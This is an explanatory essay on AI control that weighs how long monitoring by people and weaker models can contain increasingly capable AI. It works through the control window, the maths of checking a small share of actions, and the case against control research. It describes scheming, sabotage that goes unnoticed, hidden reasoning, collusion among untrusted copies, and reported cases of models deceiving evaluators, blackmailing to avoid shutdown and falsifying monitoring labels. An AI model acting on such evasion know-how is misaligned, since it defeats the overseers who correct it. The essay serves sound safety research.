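# How long AI control can last as AI systems outgrow the people and weaker models that check them

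## What AI control is and why it depends on the capability gap

AI control is an approach to AI safety in which developers set up safeguards so that an AI system cannot cause a catastrophe even if it is trying to. The safeguards include people who review what the system does, weaker AI models that monitor it, restrictions on what it can access, and ordinary computer security. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the research non-profit Redwood Research, made the general case for the approach in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024). They had in mind catastrophes that begin inside an AI company. For example, the system could copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside machine, or hack the company's data centre and use the computers there for its own purposes.

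Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system that does not want to cause such harm. The host of episode 27 of AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI safety research, says that an aligned AI does not want to take over the world, whereas a controlled AI could not do so even if it tried. A developer can pursue both, so that a catastrophe would require both to fail. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says it works on control because nobody can currently guarantee that highly capable AI systems will act as people intend, and because the usual safeguards against misuse do not protect against an AI that deliberately tries to defeat them.

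People in the field often call any AI that is both safe and useful "aligned". Greenblatt and Shlegeris think this is a very bad habit. Safety that comes from control lasts only as long as someone keeps monitoring the system, and people who believe it is aligned may stop.

### Scheming, and the company with spies in it

AI control guards against scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims while working to gain power to pursue them. Testing tends to reveal ordinary faults, but a scheming system would try to pass the tests and might sabotage experiments that could expose it.

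AI control plans for scheming even without evidence that a particular model schemes, because no reliable test rules it out. A model may behave well because it is trustworthy or in order to appear trustworthy. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris said he would be surprised if developers could get their estimate of the chance of scheming below 5% by the time AI systems can do catastrophic harm. He also doubted that a company with careless competitors would shelve a model over a risk of that size. If he is right, some companies will run models they suspect of scheming, and they will need ways to do so without disaster.

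A company that takes security seriously cannot establish that every employee is loyal, so it assumes that some of them work for somebody else and designs its systems to stay secure anyway. It then only has to work out what a disloyal employee could get away with, not which employees are disloyal. Greenblatt and Shlegeris want AI companies to treat their own models the same way.

The comparison fails in one important way, as Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours. Probably fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so when one employee reviews another's sensitive proposal, the reviewer is very likely honest. With copies of a single AI model, probably either all of them are scheming or none are, so a copy asked to review another's work may be an accomplice. Other differences favour the company. A developer controls almost everything an AI system sees, whereas human spies can meet their handlers after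 work, and any evidence against one copy also counts against the rest.

### Why people and weak models are trusted for different reasons

A suspect model's own assurances are not enough to show that it is safe, so control relies on trusted labour, which is work by people or AI models that a company can count on not to sabotage safety. The company trusts these models because they are too weak to scheme, but it trusts people for quite different reasons.

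Employees are able to deceive their company, but it trusts them because few want to, and those few are unlikely to be colluding with the colleague who checks their work. A weak model can be trusted because it lacks the ability to scheme. Greenblatt and Shlegeris wrote in 2024 that, short of a scientific breakthrough, showing that a model lacks this ability was the only way they knew to rule out scheming with confidence. They considered GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, safe in this respect because, although it might make mistakes or be tricked, it was not capable enough to plausibly be carrying out a secret plan of its own.

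An untrusted model is one capable enough that nobody can rule out scheming. It may still be entirely benign.

A company cannot keep strengthening its trusted models just by making them smarter, because past some point they become too capable to trust. People do not become more able as quickly as AI models do, either. Tools and training help both people and trusted models to some extent, and a breakthrough in alignment research might one day give companies another way to vouch for strong models. Without such a breakthrough, there is a rough limit to how capable trusted people and models can become, while untrusted models keep improving.

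Trusted labour is also scarce. In Shlegeris's working scenario, set around 2028, a company has about 1,000 research staff and 100,000 copies of its newest model, each running about 16 times faster than a person. The copies are equivalent to roughly 1.6 million workers at human speed, or 1,600 for each member of staff. The staff can check only a small share of the copies' work, and if the number of copies grows tenfold, that share falls to a tenth of what it was. A company could therefore lose control of its AIs because they produce too much work to check, even if its staff could evaluate any single piece of it.

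### The dependence on a small gap

The capability gap is the difference in ability between trusted labour and the strongest untrusted model. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt and Shlegeris write that their methods depend on "a sufficiently small gap in capabilities" between trusted labour and the most capable AI, and that it will be impossible to keep wildly superintelligent systems safe by these methods alone.

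A wide capability gap undermines control in two ways. The safeguards stop working because reviewers can no longer tell a harmful action from a harmless one, and the company can no longer reliably test whether they work. To test them, a company asks a team of people to play the AI's part and look for ways to cause a disaster. If the AI is better at this than the team, the team's failure to find a way means little, and the company could pass the point where control ends without noticing. Even for early systems, Greenblatt and Shlegeris discount such results heavily. When the exercise yields an estimate below 1% for the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model, they would guess that the true figure is 5% to 20%.

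Whether the capability gap is too large for control depends largely on whether people can still understand the AI's work when they have time to study it. A modestly superhuman system is better or faster than top experts but produces work that a human team could understand. For example, it might write in an afternoon a program that would take good engineers a month, but those engineers could work out what the program does after a week or two with the code. A wildly superhuman system does work that a human team could not do, or could not understand, even with months and good tools. Greenblatt and Shlegeris give the example of an AI that designs new proteins by a process of thought that nobody can reconstruct. The protein works, but specialists cannot say how the AI arrived at it or whether it does anything else.

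Superhuman skill is harmless in most fields, such as playing Go. Greenblatt and Shlegeris worry about superhuman skill in hacking, persuasion, and the manipulation of scientific results or conceptual arguments. An AI that is far better than humans at one of these could be beyond control even if it is ordinary at nearly everything else. But Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that control probably still helps with "moderately superhuman" systems, though he admitted that the phrase is vague.

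### The control window

If control is unnecessary for weak systems and hopeless for very strong ones, it matters most in between. The control window is the range of AI capability in which a system could take over, but control can stop it. Its lower edge is the weakest system that could take over if nobody tried to stop it, and its upper edge is the weakest system that control can no longer stop. Better safeguards and better trusted labour raise the upper edge.

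Both edges are levels of ability, and levels of ability are not dates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a single score measures how able an AI system is. With no safeguards, the weakest system that could take over scores 100. With good safeguards, it scores 140. The window is 40 points wide. Suppose also that AI becomes transformatively useful at 120, meaning that it can substantially reduce the risk from later AI systems, for instance by speeding up safety research many times over. Only the upper 20 points then offer work of that value. How long any of this lasts depends on how fast the score of the newest systems rises:

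| Points gained per month | Time to cross the whole window | Time to cross the transformatively useful part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 months | 10 months |
| 5 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 20 | 2 months | 1 month |

Crossing the same 40 points takes nearly two years at the pace in the top row and two months at the pace in the bottom row. A faster pace proportionally reduces the time gained from better safeguards, so raising the upper edge by 10 points adds five months at the slowest pace and two weeks at the fastest. The pace may also increase within the window, since AI systems that can speed up safety research can presumably speed up the building of stronger AI too. A developer that stops building stronger systems at 130 can stay in the window for as long as it is willing to wait and its rivals allow it to.

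AI ability does not fit on one scale, and nobody knows how capable an AI must be to become transformatively useful or uncontrollable. In a Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt and Shlegeris roughly estimate that if companies build stronger AI as fast as they can, the first uncontrollable AI will arrive perhaps six months or a year after the first AI that is both transformatively useful and controllable. They think that gap is reasonably likely to be too short.

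### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about how long control can last often mix up whether a usable window exists, how much calendar time it gives, and whether the work done in that time makes any difference. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates three similar worries in *AI for AI safety* (2025). They concern what he calls the "sweet spot", a range in which AI can radically improve humanity's ability to handle the danger but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. (The lower edge of the sweet spot depends on how useful the AI is, while that of the control window depends on how dangerous it is.) The sweet spot might not exist, because any AI able to help that much could also defeat the countermeasures. Developers might pass through it too fast for it to matter. Or they might have enough time but fail to get useful work out of the AI.

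On the illustrative scale, the first worry is that AI becomes transformatively useful at 145 rather than 120. Control would still work on some dangerous systems, but none that could do the work people wanted from them. The second worry is about the pace of progress, and the third can't be shown on the scale.

Separating these questions makes it clearer what each piece of evidence can settle. An experiment in which safeguards contain a strong model bears on whether there is a window, but not on how long it lasts. A forecast of very fast progress implies a shorter window, but not that there is none. Even a long window is of little use if the AI produces slop, which is work that looks good but is wrong or empty, without any intent to deceive. A short window could still be valuable. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest that transformatively useful AI might speed up research about thirtyfold. At that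 rate, six months would yield fifteen years' worth of research, provided that the research was sound and nothing else held it up.

The main camps differ over which of these questions is most troubling. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think a usable window is likely, and hope developers can extend it by holding off on stronger systems. Mark Xu, in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, would split research effort about evenly between alignment and control. John Wentworth, in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), argues that control targets the wrong stage, because most of the danger comes from later and stronger systems. As Carlsmith reads them, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, believe that AI labour will not be both safe and helpful until people with enhanced abilities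 have made radical progress on alignment. Carlsmith is more hopeful about using AI labour for safety, and sees the sweet spot as a natural place to slow down. UK AISI has mapped disagreements among experts, including over whether control and the monitoring of AI actions will be enough to prevent harm.

Greenblatt is also among the researchers who plan for what follows control. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), he assumes that control becomes infeasible once AI systems are capable enough, and examines how to prepare for a handoff, the point at which people stop checking AI systems and let them run safety research and strategy themselves.

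## The argument that control can last long enough to be useful

Any handoff depends on work done beforehand, while people can still control AI systems. Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued in their 2024 Redwood Research essay that control can last long enough for that work. They claimed this only for the first transformatively useful systems, and thought companies could build the safeguards without any scientific breakthrough.

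### Three thresholds

The argument turns on the order in which AI passes three thresholds:

- An AI is very dangerous if it could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, when nobody takes countermeasures.
- It is transformatively useful if it could substantially reduce the risk from its successors.
- It is uncontrollable if it is so good at evading safeguards, or at sabotaging the tests of those safeguards, that controlling it is no longer feasible. It might still be safe, but only because it was aligned.

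Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect AI to become both very dangerous and transformatively useful before it becomes uncontrollable. If they are right, control will still work on some systems that are capable enough to do the work people want from them.

They also count it as a success if a company catches an AI trying to cause a catastrophe, because they think the company would then be far more likely to shut the system down until someone has a credible solution. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was less sure of this in a 2024 dialogue with Greenblatt, *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* He thought such evidence could help slow AI development, but that it would rarely be conclusive and that commercial pressure would push companies to carry on.

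The argument first has to show that useful AI will also be dangerous. Greenblatt and Shlegeris start from a list by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, of jobs that a responsible company might give its AI systems. They include alignment research, finding and fixing security holes, detecting rogue AIs, and helping to enforce international agreements. To speed up all of this, an AI would need broad knowledge, the ability to make complicated plans, skill in software and research, and a good understanding of its own situation. Such an AI could probably also survive on its own outside the company and gather power there. So a company can't just wait for an AI that is useful but harmless.

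### Why useful AI might still be controllable

It is harder to show that an AI can be useful without being uncontrollable. Control would probably fail against a system that was wildly superhuman at hacking, persuasion or manipulating research, so Greenblatt and Shlegeris consider how a company could end up with such a system.

Proponents of control doubt that the first useful AI systems will be wildly superhuman at everything, because a weaker system would already have been useful. A company can run a huge number of copies at high speed, so an AI roughly as able as a top human scientist would transform research just by being cheap and fast.

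A company might also train for a dangerous skill on purpose. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that control would not work on their protein-designing AI if it might be scheming. But the company could keep the protein-design program separate and let a general-purpose AI use it as a human scientist would. Greenblatt and Shlegeris also think the jobs on Karnofsky's list probably don't require wildly superhuman skill in a dangerous field.

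Greenblatt and Shlegeris take more seriously the possibility that an AI acquires a dangerous skill by accident. If the only large body of training text were chat logs of people extorting and manipulating one another, an AI might become a superb extortionist before it was good at much else. They think real training is different, because there are only a few dangerous fields, and skill in each tends to rise with general ability unless a company trains on it disproportionately. They also thought the language models of 2024 had strengths and weaknesses not wildly different from people's. They gave a 30–40% chance that early transformatively useful AI would get a large part of its abilities by imitating human thinking, which would help keep its strengths and weaknesses fairly close to people's. But they had few data points and named this as one of their main uncertainties.

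Habryka's most important objection was that an AI might use far more ability in pursuing its own aims than people could elicit in tests. Language models are already vastly better than people at predicting the next word of a text, yet nobody can get them to apply that skill to other tasks. Greenblatt replied that control only has to account for the abilities the AI can elicit from itself, though he agreed that the problem could be bad with wildly superhuman skills.

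In *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked whether a language model could suddenly become good at breaking out of a data centre, since models sometimes become good at unexpected things, such as writing limericks. Greenblatt counted this among his top five concerns. Shlegeris answered that the jump would have to be very large, for example to an AI that could write, at the first attempt, code that exploits an unknown flaw in the Linux operating system yet looks normal to a weaker model reading it.

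### Hacking and code-breaking in 2026

AI has since come much closer to Shlegeris's example. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. In another test, built from 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, it found and used two others that nobody had reported.

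This makes Astra very dangerous in the wrong hands, but not "wildly superhuman" as Greenblatt and Shlegeris use the phrase. They compare an AI with a team of people who have months and good tools, while OpenAI's threshold involves no such comparison. Human specialists also find flaws in browsers and operating systems, and the software's maintainers can confirm and repair a flaw once they know where it is. On this evidence, Astra works faster and more cheaply than experts, but they can still understand what it does.

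Cryptography is a less clear case. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so human cryptographers presumably missed them for as long as those systems have been in use. If so, the models did something a human team could not have done in a few months. People evidently understand the results well enough to recommend newer standards without the same weaknesses, but the companies are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't judge how hard the reasoning is to follow.

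Some results of such work are much easier for people to check than others. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other is a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affects systems now in use. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, the HAWK attack is extremely easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack only speeds up a calculation, so running it is less conclusive. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but a human expert often has to judge whether the proof establishes the right statement.

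In all these cases, people asked the AI for flaws and it reported them. A scheming AI would have reason not to report what it found, and reviewers would have no demonstration to alert them to a flaw concealed in ordinary code. The results are therefore better evidence of the models' ability than of whether reviewers would notice a model using that ability against them.

The cryptographic attacks are research advances as well as potential weapons, so hacking skill and general ability do seem to have grown together, as Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected. Their claim that companies won't need to train for dangerous skills looks weaker, because a company may want a superhuman hacker even if it doesn't need one. Finding and fixing security holes is on Karnofsky's list, and OpenAI wants defenders to use Astra for that.

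OpenAI describes one serious incident, in which AI agents compromised a third party's systems during an earlier test of hacking ability. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and concluded from later testing that the safeguards it was already using in its products would have prevented the incident. This suggests that the incident did not depend on extraordinary skill alone. That fits what Shlegeris told Filan in 2024, that many of the early risks come from companies giving AI systems the same freedom as employees and not treating them as possible adversaries.

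### Persuasion

In 2024, neither Shlegeris nor Greenblatt thought language models were especially persuasive. Greenblatt said that control could "pretty likely handle" an AI as good at manipulation as the best humans, though with difficulty. In December 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* still found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

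A clear one came six months later in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports nearly 19,000 text conversations in which an AI or a person tried to persuade someone. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them a further 4.6 points. Coaching from the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations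 for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did only as well as the coached debaters.

AI has therefore probably passed the level of persuasiveness that Greenblatt was fairly confident of handling, at least in text, though debaters are not quite the manipulators he had in mind. But the lead is modest, and it disappears under a restriction that a company could impose. Shifting a stranger's view on a policy question by about 13 points is also far short of persuading a trained employee to help an AI escape. However, the models in the study, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were older than Astra.

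### Hidden reasoning and the manipulation of research

A company must also control AI systems that lack wildly superhuman skills, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris concede that their optimism about this is hard to justify briefly. An untrusted model could, under some conditions, defeat any single safeguard they have thought of. They are optimistic because they have worked through many cases and concluded that an AI would struggle to get around all the safeguards a careful company could afford to use at once.

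The argument rests heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a model like GPT-4 is not scheming and can monitor stronger models. Its proponents would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were colluding against its developers. The second is that AI systems do most of their long reasoning in text that people can read. They thought control could still work if some tasks involved the equivalent of three months of human thought in unreadable form, but not if they involved the equivalent of a thousand years.

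The assumption that a model's reasoning will be readable has become harder to rely on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor, and that it can sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed when testers tell it to. The finding is almost as relevant to control despite those instructions, because control assumes hostile intent and depends only on what a model can do. It matters most for the manipulation of research, because a subtly misleading experiment may look just like a sound one, whereas a break-in leaves traces and a broken cipher can be demonstrated.

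Habryka also worried that scheming AIs would have every reason to make their developers think less clearly about alignment, for example by giving them arguments that set groups of staff against each other. Greenblatt called this a pretty serious concern. He thought an AI would struggle to do it consistently without training correcting the habit, but admitted that a large organisation might find the countermeasures hard to implement.

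### How much time the argument provides

Greenblatt and Shlegeris's 2024 time estimates are informed guesses that they did not derive from a model. Their figure of six months to a year applies to a developer that builds stronger AI as fast as it can. But they expected other developers to create a large risk of their own only one to three years after the leading developers reached transformatively useful AI. A leading developer that declined to build uncontrollable AI could use that time for safety work.

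Greenblatt and Shlegeris give an example in which control and other safety measures take three months to set up, and making all earlier safety work obsolete would take 30 years of research at today's human pace. An AI that speeds up research 30 times would do that research in one year, so the project would take 15 months including setup. An AI that speeds up research 3,000 times would do it in about four days, but the project would still take just over three months because of the setup. The second AI is a hundred times faster but shortens the project by less than a factor of five. They conclude that there is limited benefit in rushing to build the more powerful AI, which might be much more dangerous.

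Fifteen months is longer than the six to twelve months they estimate a racing developer would have. That developer would need a 40-fold speed-up to finish within a year, or a 120-fold speed-up to finish within six months. They estimate that a developer that held back would have a lead of one to three years, which is enough time unless the lead is near the bottom of that range. If the research needed 60 years at human pace, the project would take 27 months, and only a developer with a long lead could complete it. Setting up control in advance would save up to three months in every case, which is one reason to practise on models that don't yet need it.

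So the argument is much stronger for a developer that waits than for one that races. Greenblatt and Shlegeris say this too, and they hope developers will hold off on uncontrollable AI for at least several years. They think useful AI could help extend the delay by making risks easier to demonstrate and rules easier to enforce. They also think the world could manage without wildly superhuman AI for decades if it had to. How much time a racing developer would have depends on the pace of AI progress, which has changed since 2024.

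Control also has to stay effective for the whole period without taking too much of a company's resources. They guess that it would take about 10% of those resources by the time AI had doubled the company's speed. If the measured risk were below 1%, they would put the real risk at 5–20%, assuming that the AI is scheming. The overall risk therefore also depends on how likely scheming is. If the chance of scheming is 10%, the overall risk is between 0.5% and 2%. If it is 50%, the overall risk is between 2.5% and 10%, which would be alarming in any other industry. Control can keep the overall risk low only if scheming is already fairly unlikely, or if companies make it less likely by other means.

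Habryka's first complaint was that nobody had a concrete plan for what the controlled AI should do with the time. Greenblatt agreed that it would be embarrassing not to have one, and offered several goals. Developers could use the AI to build systems so well aligned that people could safely hand over to them, or to find ways of controlling or aligning somewhat stronger systems. Or they could use the advantages the AI gave them to work with governments to prevent anyone from building more powerful AI for a long time. None of these goals requires a complete solution to alignment, but all leave some of the problem to later AI systems, which is where Wentworth thinks most of the danger lies.

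An AI that is scheming may not do its best work. Greenblatt discussed a difficult case in which the AI reasons for hours in a form that people can't read. He put the chance of getting it to perform well on long tasks at roughly seven in ten, given plenty of training examples. He stressed that he meant work that looks good to people, which may not actually be good.

### Where human checks stop

According to the three-threshold argument, control ends at some point, but the argument includes little detail on how. Carlsmith examines this more closely in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025). He is mainly concerned with what he calls superhuman strategies, which are ways of seizing power that people could not have devised, or could not recognise as harmful while an AI was carrying them out.

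If people can't think of a strategy an AI might use, they can't block it in advance, but someone watching might still recognise it in time. If they can't recognise it either, watching doesn't help. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 seem to show AI finding things that people had not found, but in the HAWK case people could confirm the result in hours, which is the more manageable kind of superhuman ability. Carlsmith notes that blocking everything in advance can be impossible even against an opponent of equal ability. A skilled thief hired to protect a painting might realise that there are too many ways to steal it to block them all, even though he could have thought of any one of them himself.

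Even reviewers who would recognise every harmful action may have time to look at only a few. Carlsmith's example is an AI that needs five harmful actions to escape, in a company that checks one action in a thousand. The chance that all five go unchecked is 0.999^5, or 99.5%. In general, if a company checks a random share *p* of actions and the harm takes *n* of them, the chance that it checks none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it checks 2% and the harm takes five actions, that is 0.98^5, or about 90%:

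| Share of actions checked | Harm takes 5 actions | Harm takes 50 actions | Harm takes 500 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 2% | 90% | 36% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 45% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Random checks work well against harm that takes hundreds of actions but badly against harm that takes only a few. If the harm takes five actions, a company would have to check about 45% of everything the AI does to bring the chance of missing all five below 5%. In Shlegeris's scenario, the AI copies do the work of 1,600 people for each employee, so each employee would have to review as much work as 720 people produce. Greenblatt told Filan to imagine people looking at something like 0.1% of actions.

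Companies can have a weaker, trusted model choose what people check instead of choosing at random. In the experiment that accompanied the 2024 essay, people could also check only 2% of the AI's code, but the trusted model picked out the most suspicious 2% for them. If that model independently has a 45% chance of picking out each harmful action, the company does as well as if people had checked 45% of everything. This saves a lot of human labour, but it makes safety depend on the weaker model's judgement, which becomes less reliable as the capability gap between the two models widens.

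Checks can also come too late. If harm takes a thousand actions and a company checks one in a thousand at random, it has a 63% chance of checking at least one of them. That helps little if the AI finishes in minutes and the reviewer doesn't look until the next morning. And sometimes there is no safe way to stop the AI. An army that relied on AI in the middle of a war might see signs of a takeover and still not dare to switch the system off.

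Carlsmith considers checks that are too few or too slow a less fundamental problem than superhuman strategies. With enough computing power, trusted AI systems could check far more than people can, and much faster. Extra checking doesn't help if neither the people nor the trusted systems can recognise such a strategy when they see it.

### Why Carlsmith trusts control for human-level AI and not for superintelligence

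Carlsmith's sweet spot is roughly the range between the thresholds for transformatively useful and uncontrollable AI. He thinks control may be able to keep AI of about human level within this range. Such an AI has limited abilities and a limited set of strategies. If people can recognise all of those strategies, superhuman strategies are no longer a problem, and only practical difficulties remain, such as finding enough reviewers. He calls this "one of humanity's most promising paths forward".

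He does not assume that people will recognise them all. An AI that is human-level on average will probably be much better than people at some things and worse at others, and it might devise an undetectable plan in a field where it excels. Astra's hacking ability is the kind of unevenness that should worry him. He is a little more cautious here than Greenblatt and Shlegeris, who expected the first useful systems to have abilities not too different from people's.

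Superintelligence removes most of these advantages. A company can't keep a superintelligence weak at hacking or persuasion, because it is by definition vastly better than people at every mental task. To secure the system's surroundings, the company would need superhuman help to foresee superhuman attacks or recognise them in progress. It would also need that help to test its defences, because a human team can't stand in for a superhuman attacker.

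That help could come from trusted systems, if developers had managed to build some that were better than human. Carlsmith thinks control might then achieve a good deal even against a superintelligence. Without such systems, the company would have to ask untrusted superintelligent systems to watch one another, which he calls "an extremely dicey game". Those systems could collude, perhaps in ways that people could neither anticipate nor detect.

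Carlsmith still sees some value in making a takeover harder, because even a superintelligence might be less inclined to attempt one that could fail. But he wants developers to rely heavily on control only temporarily, with comparatively weak systems, and to use those systems' labour to learn how to shape an AI's motivations. He thinks developers would need some success at this well before they build a superintelligence, and a mature science of it by the time they do.

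## The argument that control ends too soon or guards the wrong stage

Even if control works on the first transformatively useful AI, it might not make the future much safer. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth accepts that an early system may have a 2–20% chance of scheming successfully, the range he hears from many researchers. But he expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone first solves technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. He therefore thinks most of the danger comes later, and that early AI matters mainly for whether it solves those problems. He describes control research as dealing only with deliberate deception in early systems.

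### Slop

In the disaster that Wentworth considers most typical, a company builds an early transformative AI and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces slop, an answer that looks fine at first glance but is flawed. Nobody can test the answer on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's life, and the company's alignment team has only worked on much weaker systems. The team believes it has a solution, the company lets the AI improve itself, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late. Safeguards against sabotage would not have helped, because the AI was not scheming.

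A commenter on the essay suggested that people would anticipate slop, since they could test the AI on problems with checkable answers. Wentworth replied that the same AI could make real breakthroughs in other fields and still produce slop about alignment. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that evaluators like. When answers are hard to verify, evaluators make predictable mistakes, and an answer that benefits from those mistakes can score higher than a correct one. Anyone can confirm the attack on HAWK by running it, but no such test exists for an argument that a training method will keep a superintelligence friendly.

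Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, partly supports this in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). His colleagues spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise AI on "hard fuzzy tasks", where quality is a matter of judgement, and made little progress. He is still hopeful, because many areas of alignment research have a usable score and judgement takes up only a small part of his team's time. A reader objected that all of research depends on judgement, including decisions about how to structure a program and which result deserves a second look. Human science corrects errors of judgement because different groups make different ones, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same errors. Leike suggests having models replicate their most interesting results, but that would not catch an error that all the copies share.

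Shlegeris called Wentworth's essay a reasonable account of control's limits, but a very unconvincing reason to give control less than about 20% of safety research. He thinks stopping early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research is good on almost any view of what comes later. He said the field had mostly studied sudden catastrophes because they are technically simpler, but he also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control. Work on this has since begun, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a June 2026 method for evaluating training meant to stop scheming AIs from holding back on alignment research. Shlegeris agrees that if an AI produces slop without scheming, the problem lies outside control.

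Eight months later, Wentworth observed that neither he nor Shlegeris had answered the other's main point. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems. Shlegeris expects the opposite, and they have not debated this. Another commenter noted that control could be five or ten times less important than dealing with slop and still be necessary, because a research team needs an AI that neither sabotages its work nor misleads it by accident.

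### The two-phase model

A commenter put numbers on Wentworth's picture. Phase one, the period of early transformative AI, carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and phase two, superintelligence, carries a 99% risk. Humanity has to get through both:

survival = (1 − phase-one risk) × (1 − phase-two risk) = 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%

The commenter assumed that an extra billion dollars for control would cut the phase-one risk from 10% to 5%, while the same sum for alignment would cut the phase-two risk from 99% to 98%. Each roughly doubles the odds of surviving its own phase, from 9:1 to 19:1 for control and from 1:99 to 1:49 for alignment. But control raises the chance of surviving both phases only from 0.9% to 0.95%, while alignment raises it to 1.8%.

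The commenter concluded that both deserve billions, so the model is no case against control. That follows if money is plentiful. But alignment gains 0.9 percentage points and control 0.05, a ratio of 18 to 1, so if researchers are scarce, these numbers support Wentworth's ranking. Other inputs reverse it:

| Phase-one risk, before and after extra control | Phase-two risk, before and after extra alignment | Survival with neither | With extra control | With extra alignment |
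| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% → 5% | 99% → 98% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 10% → 5% | 99% → 98.95% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 0.945% |
| 10% → 5% | 50% → 48% | 45% | 47.5% | 46.8% |
| 10% → 5% | 20% → 10% | 72% | 76% | 81% |
| 5% → 2.5% | 2% → 1% | 93.1% | 95.6% | 94.1% |

Control is the better option when alignment is so hard that money barely helps, as in the second and third rows, or when early AI is more dangerous than later AI, as in the last. Estimates of the overall risk vary widely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The last row has an overall risk in that range, though the split between the phases is invented.

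The model also treats the phases as separate, so it leaves out the main reason for control, which is that controlled AI is supposed to do research that makes phase two safer. In the commenter's example, control would match alignment if the research it protected lowered the phase-two risk from 99% to about 98.1%. If the research was slop and led a company to build a superintelligence it would otherwise have delayed, control could lower the chance of survival. So the ranking depends less on the 10% and the 99% than on whether early AI does good alignment research.

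Wentworth thinks adding more phases makes this harder. Each generation of AI would have to get the next one to work on the real problem, up to superintelligence. If there were five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the whole chain would have a 59% chance. A defender of control replied that people only need to reach AI systems trustworthy and capable enough to replace human safety researchers, and that those systems need not be superintelligent. That shortens the part of the chain that people have to manage, but the later steps still have to go well.

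### A window of 25 points

Wentworth's objection would apply even if control lasted for years. Alec Harris argued in 2026 that control probably won't last that long, and that the field should put about eight times as much effort into alignment as into control.

Harris values control by the amount of alignment research people can do during the control window. The best window would therefore be wide and come late, when AI systems are most useful, but Harris expects it to be narrow and early. Taking over the world is hard, so an AI that can do it must already be very capable, and control has to contain a formidable opponent from the start. Suppose the weakest AI able to take over without control scores 200 on some scale of ability. A few easy and effective safeguards might raise the score needed to 225. Any further work on control then has to hold back an AI that scores more than 225 and is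 trying to defeat it.

Alignment researchers face problems with training methods and data, not an opponent trying to defeat them. Harris expects their work to get harder at a slower rate than AI gets smarter. However, the 25 points are invented, so they illustrate a narrow window but are not evidence that one exists.

The claim that alignment will last longer than control depends on how training changes models. Harris thinks that models learn fairly benign, human-like characters from text, and that erasing them would take a great deal of reinforcement learning (training that rewards results). But in *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed*, Harris also expects companies to rely increasingly on reinforcement learning over long tasks, and this to push AI systems towards seeking power. If so, alignment could fail early too.

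Leike had a similar worry in early 2025, when models trained heavily by reward were cheating on tests and deceiving evaluators. By January 2026 he thought the worry had not held up. In automated audits, where one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 did better still. Blackmail by models trying to avoid being shut down fell to essentially zero. This supports Harris, but the audits can't rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected a test. Leike's best guess was that such suspicion played a minor part. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which models from several developers did things such as sabotaging code and falsifying labels used to monitor AI.

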